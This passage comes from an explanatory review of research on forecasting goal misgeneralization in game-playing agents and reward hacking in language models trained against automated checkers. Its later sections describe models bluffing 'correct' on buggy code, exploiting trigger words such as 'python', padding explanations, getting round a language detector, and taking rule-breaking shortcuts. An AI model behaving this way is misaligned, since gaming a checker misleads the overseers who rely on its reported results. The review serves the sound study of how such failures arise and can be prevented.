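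A forecaster could have predicted from the numbers of keys and chests that the agent would learn to value keys. Matthew Barnett proposed the environment in 2019 as a simple way to show a misaligned goal, so his choice was a successful forecast, but about a task designed to produce the failure. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it picks up keys more often than it opens chests, which fits the idea that nearer events are easier to learn from, but they did not vary how often either event happened. A forecaster would have found it hard to foresee that the agent would sometimes spend the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which were displayed in the top right corner of the screen.

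### When the distinguishing cases come too late

In the monster gridworld of Shah and colleagues, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which each destroy one monster on contact. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained some agents on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, and tested them on 200-step episodes. These agents kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and picked up fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

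A forecaster who knew the episode length and roughly how long the monsters survive could have identified both the proxy and the situation in which it would fail. But the forecaster couldn't have determined from the specification how strongly the trained agents would prefer shields to apples. Their preference turned out to be intermediate, as they collected fewer shields and more apples than an agent that always preferred shields would have. As in Hubinger and colleagues' example of the button and the lamp, the agents' experience contained the relevant information, since apples had earned points and shields never had. This information made little difference because an agent with the wrong preference did well in training anyway.

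The tree gridworld is harder to forecast because the agent changes its own training data. The agent gains a point for each tree it chops down, and new trees grow faster when more are standing. At each step, the chance of a new tree is about 29 per cent with nine trees standing, 22 per cent with five and 9 per cent with one, but one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously and the world never resets. At first it chopped so badly that getting faster always increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fitted everything it had experienced. It then became good enough to cut down every tree, and received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum growth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

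A forecaster can work out from the formula for tree growth that fast chopping will eventually fail. But the number of trees the agent encounters depends on its skill, so the training distribution isn't fixed in advance. The forecaster would also have to predict how quickly the agent improves and whether it learns to chop more slowly before the trees run out.

Shah and colleagues also report an agent that learned a wrong goal even though nobody had designed its training to produce one. Another research team had trained the agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order, sometimes alongside a partner that already knew the order. When Shah and colleagues paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. It received its past rewards as input, so it had the information needed to detect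 the mistake. The training objective may have encouraged following, because it included a separate task of predicting the partner's position.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that describing a task by the goals that fit it does not predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one. They also point out that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens.

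### How rare can the distinguishing levels be?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measured how many distinguishing levels an agent needs in training. The experimenters built three maze games and varied the share of such levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. The standard method, called domain randomization, draws each level at random from a fixed distribution. It needed very different shares in the three games:

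| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. The two cheese games have the same kind of maze, network and reward, yet one needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels as the other. In CoinRun, a 2 per cent share was enough. A forecaster therefore can't apply one game's threshold to another.

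The study's theorem doesn't provide a threshold either. If an agent can earn at most 1 point on any level and distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 points per level on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible score could therefore produce such an agent. This shows that a proxy could survive, but not that training would favour it. Training for substantially longer made agents in the dish game slightly more robust.

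The experimenters compared this with methods that look for levels with high regret, meaning levels on which the agent scores much lower than it could. An agent that follows a proxy has high regret on distinguishing levels, so these methods should show it more of them. One method stores the levels with the highest regret and repeats them. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels to create similar ones. To estimate regret, the experimenters either compared the agent's recent score with its best score so far on that level, or used an algorithm that calculated the best possible score exactly.

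All the regret-based methods avoided learning the proxy goal in the corner game when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret avoided it in all three games even at 0.001 per cent. When its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

With estimated regret, however, ACCEL did worse than random levels in keys and chests. The distinguishing levels there had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance. Its best score so far was a poor estimate of what it could have scored, so the estimate of its regret was too low. The same game and the same share of distinguishing levels can therefore lead to different goals depending on how training chooses its levels, so a forecaster needs to know that method as well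 as the distribution the levels come from.

### Recorded predictions about a maze agent

In 2023, a team led by Alex Turner (TurnTrout) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had been trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. The team wrote down predictions during the project, and before publishing the results, Turner invited readers to do the same in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The agent had already been trained, and everyone could read about how similar agents had behaved. The forecasters therefore had more to go on than the task's specification, though they had not yet examined this agent closely.

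*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) reports that the agent reached the cheese in 69.1 per cent of mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. A forecast that it would always follow the corner proxy would therefore have been wrong in most of these mazes. Mazes could be as small as 3 × 3, which probably raised the figure, because the cheese can't be far from the corner in a small maze.

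Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether the agent was more likely to take cheese that was closer in a straight line, after controlling for path length. For an agent that simply valued the cheese and discounted it over time, only the number of steps would matter. The first analysis supported the prediction, but some of the distances it used were closely correlated. Peli, another member of the team, reanalysed 5,239 mazes with a fork. Three distances predicted whether the agent took the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Leaving out the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a second batch of runs it did not lower accuracy at all, so the prediction has only weak support.

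Two of the team's other expectations did worse. After watching videos of the agent, the team expected it to be more likely to take the cheese when the fork was close to the corner. The first analysis found the opposite, but Peli concluded that this result was also a statistical artefact. The team also expected the agent to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the top right, and at first dismissed behaviour that fitted neither as exceptions. They later decided that its goals were more complicated, because in some mazes it settled well short of the top right region. Turner also published some numerical predictions, but they concern a technique for editing networks and can't be scored as forecasts of the agent's goals.

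One reader answered a list of questions about which distances would matter after allowing for the others. Six of the answers can be checked against Peli's analysis:

| "The agent is more likely to take the cheese the closer..." | Reader's probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the cheese is to the fork, by path | 73% | Supported |
| the cheese is to the fork, in a straight line | 70% | Weakly supported |
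| the cheese is to the corner, in a straight line | 90% | Supported |
| the cheese is to the corner, by path | 92% | Not supported |
| the fork is to the corner, in a straight line | 35% | Not supported |
| the fork is to the corner, by path | 32% | Not supported |

If we count the weakly supported statement as true and the unsupported ones as false, the average squared error is 0.21. Answering 50 per cent to every question would give 0.25. The fourth answer accounts for about two-thirds of the error, and without it the average is 0.08. It is also the hardest to judge, because the length of the path from the cheese to the corner predicts the agent's choices when used alone, but its effect reverses once the straight-line distance is included. Peli advises against interpreting the reversal.

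Another reader expected the agent to go for the cheese only within about five squares, and thought that straight-line distance would matter rather than path length. Peli found a fairly smooth effect of distance and much stronger evidence for path length. This reader had discussed the results with the team beforehand, so having some inside knowledge didn't guarantee a good forecast.

The agent kept track of the cheese even in mazes where the agent went elsewhere. The team found eleven channels about halfway through the network whose activity followed the cheese's position. They could often draw the agent to a different part of the maze by setting a single value in one of these channels. A forecast that "the agent will learn the corner instead of the cheese" therefore described the trained agent poorly. The agent resembled those of Dorn, Alex and Krueger, which had mixtures of goals that the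 researchers often couldn't explain.

### Predicting preferences from an agent's training history

Brown and Young attempt to predict such mixtures. They trained 298 maze agents, each on one target object or on two in turn. Every target combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. In some cases the maze also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. For the tests, they added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any.

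A single score per object predicts about 90 per cent of an agent's held-out preferences. Because the scores come from the same agent's choices on other pairs, this figure measures only how coherent the preferences are, not how well anyone could predict them from training.

These agents' general preference for shape over colour is the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem and the red line. Both teams used convolutional networks, so a forecaster who relied on a general preference for shape in such networks would have been wrong about the gem. Brown and Young's results suggest that the choice of colours and shapes could be one reason for the difference. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence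 of any feature, which a forecaster could perhaps have guessed from the pictures because the maze walls were also black. The two teams' networks and mazes also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested which difference was responsible.

Early goals persisted even when the second target shared no feature with the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature led to reward in the second stage. When the two targets shared a feature, training on the first could block learning about the second target's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Going to red objects already earned it reward, so training put little pressure on it to learn the shape. The order of two targets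 with a shared feature could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young's forecasting method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with a small set of numbers in place of a network of 4.8 million weights. It describes an object by a list $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The value of the object is

$$v = \phi \cdot Sw,$$

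where $w$ holds ten numbers that change during the simulated training and $S$ is a fixed table of how strongly they affect each feature. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to go to it. The simulation repeatedly adjusts $w$ to make the agent more likely to reach its current target, until the target's value approaches a fixed level $1/\tau$. If $w$ starts at zero, training on a target $\phi$ gives another object $\phi'$ the value

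$$v' = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi' \cdot M\phi}{\phi \cdot M\phi}, \qquad M = SS^{T}.$$

The table $M$ measures how similar the features are for this kind of network. The entry for a feature paired with itself measures how readily agents learn to value that feature. The fitted values of these entries are 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black.

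With these numbers, after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63 per cent of the target's value and a red ring only 25 per cent, so the agent should choose the blue cross more often. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond has 42 per cent and a red ring 47 per cent, so the agent should slightly favour colour over shape. The formula also accounts for the blocking, because an agent trained on a red diamond already gives a red cross 42 per cent of the value it needs, and the second stage has to add only the other 58 per cent.

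To test the method, Brown and Young fitted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to some agents and predicted the choices of the others. They measured the gap between the predicted and observed probabilities of the three outcomes (one object, the other, or neither) with a loss that is zero for a perfect prediction. The first column below shows the loss when they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. The second shows the loss when they fitted the models only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two.

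| Model | Loss on held-out histories | Loss on two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The full method clearly beats the model that uses only the last stage, which is a harder baseline than equal probabilities. The lowest loss that any model with one score per object and agent could achieve on the whole dataset is 0.092, so there is room for improvement. Brown and Young also report that, when an agent clearly preferred one of two objects, the method correctly predicted which one in 79 per cent of cases. Those agents were included in the fitting, but the loss was almost the same for fitted agents (0.151) as for held-out ones, so the accuracy on new agents is probably similar.

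The method makes level 4 forecasts, because its 57 fitted numbers come from the behaviour of other trained agents. The description of a maze with a red cross doesn't show that crosses count for about twice as much as red. But the second column of the table suggests that a forecaster could train agents on single targets, measure how they generalize, and then predict the effects of longer training histories without running them.

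A forecaster would still have to know which features matter. Brown and Young built their objects from a few separate colours and shapes, whereas the goals learned in CoinRun involved a direction and a wall. Brown and Young also used only one architecture and one training algorithm. They trained each agent only once, so their results can't separate errors in the method from chance differences between agents with the same training history. No forecast from that history could predict those differences.

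## Language models trained on checkable rewards

In the game-playing experiments, pursuing the proxy usually earned the same reward during training as pursuing the intended goal. Language models add another problem, because the program that grades their answers can reward wrong ones. In *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a model answers questions, a program called a verifier or checker grades the answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The verifier might compare a number with a known solution or run the model's code against tests.

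Some answers are easier to check than others. A model asked whether a function is correct can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, and running the function confirms this. Ordinary tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because the function may fail on an input that nobody tried. Agents in SpecBench passed the visible tests in this way, with programs that failed hidden ones. A checker that rewards "correct" whenever its tests find no fault will also reward that answer for every buggy function whose faults the tests miss.

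Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, forecast when training will teach a model to exploit a reward that accepts "correct" as the answer for a buggy program. In one of their items, a function should return the $n$th term of an arithmetic progression, $a + (n-1)d$, but computes $a + (n-2)d$. A valid counterexample is $a = 1$, $n = 5$ and $d = 2$, for which the function returns 7 instead of 9. When a program is buggy, they call the answer "correct" a bluff and the answer "buggy" with a counterexample an attempt. Honesty is the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy. These terms describe the model's answers, not its intentions. The reward function gave credit for "correct" without running any tests, so every buggy program stood in for one whose bug the tests would miss.

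### Comparing two payoffs

Suppose a bluff always pays $b$, a valid attempt pays $r$, and the model's attempts are valid with probability $p$. An attempt then earns $pr$ on average. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If $k$ of the $n$ answers are bluffs, the expected average is $[kb + (n-k)pr]/n$. Subtracting it from each payoff gives

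$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}(pr - b).$$

Whatever the mix of answers, training favours attempts if $pr > b$ and bluffs if $pr < b$. The baseline forecast is therefore that honesty survives when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

The ratio $r/b$ must exceed about 1.30 ($1/0.77$) for a model with $p = 0.77$ and about 1.16 for a model with $p = 0.86$. If $b = 0.6$ and $r = 0.7$, an attempt earns the first model 0.539 on average, which is less than $b$, and the second 0.602, which is slightly more. The same reward should therefore teach the first model to bluff and the second to keep trying.

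The designers choose $b$ and $r$, so both are part of the task specification. But $p$ is measured on the model before this training begins, which puts the forecast at level 3. The forecast also identifies the shortcut, which is to give the unchecked verdict every time. It compares the rewards for two answers, whereas Cruz and colleagues compared the extractability of two features in their reward experiments with GPT-2.

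### Seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the forecast on code and on two other tasks. In Datalog, a simple logic language, the model had to decide whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. An attempt meant answering "underivable" and listing everything that does follow, which a program can check. A program could also check a proof that the goal is derivable, but the reward function gave $b$ for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this answer was the counterpart of "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov first gave some of the Datalog models extra training that rewarded only checked answers, which raised $p$. They call these models sharpened.

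The third task was school mathematics. A right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and "I don't know" scored 0. Adding $\lambda$ to all three payoffs doesn't change which answers training favours, so this reward is equivalent to one with $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. With $p = 0.701$, the model should keep answering if $\lambda$ is below $p/(1-p) = 2.34$. Here the shortcut is to say "I don't know" to problems the model could solve.

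A run survived if honesty was at least 60 per cent at the end and collapsed if it was at most 20 per cent. The last two columns give the values of $pr/b$ closest to the threshold at which every run had the same outcome:

| Task and starting model | $p$ | All collapsed | All survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
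| Same, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 collapsed, although three code runs between 1.25 and 1.6 were still undecided when training stopped. Below 1, the forecast was wrong about five runs of the two-level Datalog model and one mathematics run, all of which survived. The code results are compatible with any threshold between 0.95 and 2. Most entries in the last two columns come from a single run.

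The clearest evidence for including $p$ comes from the three-level Datalog task with $r/b = 1.39$. None of three runs from the original model survived ($pr/b = 0.92$), but all three from the sharpened model did ($pr/b = 1.07$). A forecast from the specification alone would have been wrong about one of the two models. However, sharpening also settled the model's answers on derivable goals, so $p$ was not the only difference between the models.

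### A race between bluffs and better attempts

When the model's success rate is below the threshold $b/r$, training makes honest attempts rarer. It can also raise the success rate, because the checker rewards only valid attempts. If the success rate passes $b/r$ while honest attempts are still common, they become more common again. Otherwise they disappear, and the collapse seems to be permanent.

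To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that gave a reward of $r$ with probability $p$, whether or not the attempt was valid. The expected reward was the same at the start, but under the lottery the model could not raise it by improving. With the two-level Datalog model at $pr/b = 0.95$, honesty in the four runs with the checker fell to between 6 and 48 per cent, then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1 per cent or below. The success rate with the checker rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which took $pr/b$ above 1. Nearly all of this rise came from the model improving rather than attempting easier problems.

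They also built a simulation of the race that uses constants fitted to other training runs, which are level 4 information. Before the runs of the three-level model at 0.92 had finished, they recorded its predictions:

- Each of three runs with the checker had a 4 to 13 per cent chance of surviving for 160 steps.
- All three lottery runs would collapse.
- The runs with the checker would stay more honest than the lottery runs.

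None of the runs with the checker survived, but they ended at 20, 36 and 47 per cent, compared with at most 0.2 per cent for the lottery. The baseline also forecast that no run would survive at 0.92, so the simulation improved on it there by predicting the gap between the two rewards. At 0.95 on the two-level task, the simulation forecast almost certain survival and the baseline forecast collapse. All four runs survived. The simulation wasn't fitted to those runs, but Bottman and Oblomkov don't report recording the prediction in advance. At 0.93, which is so close to the threshold that a forecaster can only give odds, two versions of the simulation gave survival chances of 15 and 59 per cent, and one of two runs survived.

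The outcome also depends on earlier training. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the two-level model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, then cut the ratio to 0.95, and the model stayed at least 89 per cent honest. Models trained at 0.95 from the start dropped below 50 per cent before recovering.

### Cases where the unchecked verdict is right

The baseline considers only buggy programs, but the training set also contains correct ones, on which "correct" is the right answer. Because the same weights produce both verdicts, learning to say "correct" about correct programs also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones. With this pull included, a training step raises honesty only if

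$$\tilde{p}\cdot\frac{r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \quad \text{where} \quad \kappa = \frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}\cdot s.$$

For each program, let $h$ be the probability that the model calls it buggy. $W_t$ is the sum of $h(1-h)$ over the buggy programs, and $W_o$ is the same sum over the correct ones, so programs with $h$ near 1/2 count most. $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate weighted by $h(1-h)$. $c$ is the difference in reward between the right and wrong verdicts on correct programs. The coupling $s$ measures how much an update on correct programs shifts the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on other buggy programs.

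For the Qwen coder, $W_o/W_t = 1.04$, $c = b$ and $s = 0.89$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.92. With the unweighted $p$, honesty should rise from the start only if $pr/b$ exceeds about 2.1. As the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, $W_o$ shrinks and the threshold falls back towards 1. Honesty should therefore fall before it rises in runs with ratios between 1 and 2.1. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder's honesty fell from 66 per cent to zero by step 30, then climbed to 39 per cent by step 100. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coder on buggy programs alone, its honesty did not dip, but it soon called every correct program buggy.

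The coupling also works in the other direction, so too large an $r$ pushes the models towards calling correct programs buggy. Measurements on the two code models before training gave an upper limit on $r$ of about 2.15 to 2.2. After training at a ratio of 2, the models called 79 and 78 per cent of correct programs correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they did so for only 45 and 52 per cent. The baseline forecast missed this second shortcut because it implies that a larger reward for counterexamples can only help. The evidence for the upper limit is one run per model at each ratio.

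On two-level Datalog, the collapsed models had stopped giving the right answer, but their activations still contained information about it. A linear probe fitted before this training ranked a derivable goal above an underivable one at least 92 per cent of the time in all ten collapsed models tested.

All these results come from a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would lower the two-level Datalog threshold to about 0.77, but they did not train any models with it.

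### Which errors in a checker lead to hacking

A bluff is one kind of false positive, meaning a wrong answer that earns a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. If a checker randomly accepts a fraction $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction $\rho^-$ of right ones, the training signal is multiplied by $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, so when both rates are 20 per cent, it keeps its direction but has 60 per cent of its strength. A model can't learn to trigger random errors, but it can learn to trigger systematic ones if it already produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

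In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added random and systematic errors to a checker for decimal arithmetic. Random errors slowed training but hardly affected the final accuracy. Systematically rejecting correct answers also only slowed training, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. One model switched to Chinese, and another got past the language detector with repetitive English words. Systematic false positives did more harm. When any answer containing "Certainly" earned a reward, accuracy levelled off below its usual value. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code with made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

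The checker's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. For example, a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low did less damage than one that accepted errors on only one side, although the second made fewer mistakes. Two measurements of the model before training predicted them better: how often it already produced the trigger, and whether answers with the trigger were right more often than its other answers. Common triggers led to collapse when they went with wrong answers and to a plateau when they went with right ones. Rare triggers that went with wrong answers tended to fade.

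It also matters whether the checker makes the same mistake on many questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each. About 13 per cent of rewarded answers were wrong before training. Afterwards, 2.5 per cent were wrong when every problem had its own accepted error, and 16 per cent on average when all the problems shared one. The runs with a shared error varied widely, with a median of 11 per cent, but at a higher learning rate all ten clearly amplified the shared error. When each problem had its own copy of the network, sharing an error made no difference.

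As with the two verdicts on code, this happens because of shared weights. When the checker accepts the wrong answer on one problem, the model becomes more likely to give that answer on others, and when the checker rejects it, the model becomes less likely to. The size of each effect depends on how often the model already gives that answer on the problem being checked, so a forecaster needs to know the model's mistakes as well as the checker's. In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a checker. The resulting accuracies differed by 8 percentage points at one learning rate and 38 at another.

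### Seven degraded checkers

A forecaster who knows the true objective can learn something from the checker alone. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used access rules that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as who is asking and which tool they want to use. A model with 4 billion weights had to explain each decision by citing the features that mattered. Because a program could identify those features exactly, the experimenters could degrade the checker in seven ways and still know the true score. They measured each checker's selection error, how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. The model's true score before training was 0.731.

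| What the checker rewarded | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact objective | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citing features that are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Citing the needed features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| The exact objective, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
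| The exact objective, with similar features confused | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| The exact objective for rules with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A language model's reading of the explanation | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The two checkers that didn't penalize extra features led the model to pad its explanations with irrelevant ones, which is reward hacking. Both checkers were optimistic, meaning they scored explanations higher on average than they deserved. The misreading checker had about the same selection error as the one that only required the needed features, but it was pessimistic and led to no padding. A forecast therefore needs both the selection error and the direction of the checker's bias. These are still not enough, because the checker that scored only the decision was also optimistic but did not cause padding. With that checker, nearly every answer stated the right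 decision and earned full reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Predicting that requires a short trial with the model.

Selection error and bias are level 1 information if we count the checker and the true objective as part of the specification. They predicted the kind of failure better than its size. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and two model families. The checker that rewarded features "enough to settle the decision" lowered the true score in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the drop was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.2 in the original runs. None of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference.

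### When hacking feeds on itself

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for hacking to grow. They divide answers into correct ones ($G$), wrong ones that the checker accepts ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and assume that it never rejects a correct answer. For each group, let $\bar{s}$ be the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. The share $q$ of accepted answers that are wrong grows exactly when

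$$(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N) + q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if moving the model from rejected answers towards correct ones also moves it towards accepted errors. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so hacking can reinforce itself. In simulations, correctness improved when $q$ started at 0.1, improved and then declined when $q$ started at 0.3, and declined throughout when $q$ started at 0.5.

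Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. The prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits but a wrong beginning. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The condition applies at one moment in training, and using it requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

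### Shortcuts that out-earn every permitted strategy

A reward can favour a shortcut even if it measures useful work accurately. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) gives two conditions for this: the task can be completed within the rules, and some strategy that breaks the rules earns more than every strategy that follows them. A fixed penalty for breaking the rules makes the best permitted strategy optimal only if the penalty is larger than the extra reward that breaking the rules can earn.

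A forecaster can check both conditions from the specification alone, so they belong to level 1. They establish that a shortcut would earn more reward, but not that a given model will find it. In Shen's experiments, training on task reward alone generally made violations that increase reward more common, even when tasks with a conflict were a minority of the training set. Useful work sometimes increased at the same time, so a forecaster who watched only performance could have missed the problem.

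### Errors that nobody planted

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers planted the checker's errors themselves and knew the right answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) is closer to practice because it measures the false positives in a real set of programming tests before training. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, this audit predicted how many wrong programs would earn a reward. Li and colleagues note that the share of such programs did not grow on individual tasks during training, so the model seems to have kept its existing errors without amplifying them.

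Moya and colleagues prove that you can't tell from a complete record of training whether accepted answers are wrong, unless the record includes other information about correctness. This is another case of unidentifiability, because the record would look the same either way. Labels for a sample of answers can help. When they checked a quarter of the accepted answers and corrected the training accordingly, their digit model reached 95.2 per cent correctness. On open-ended tasks, even those labels may be hard to get.

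The largest model in these controlled experiments had 7 billion weights, and Bottman and Oblomkov's runs lasted at most 200 steps. Larger models might start with a higher $p$, which would favour honest attempts, but they might also find triggers that smaller models never produce. Shen suspects that more capable models could learn subtler violations in complex tasks, but has not tested this. No one has tested whether the $pr/b$ threshold holds for a large model whose checker has several unknown errors.
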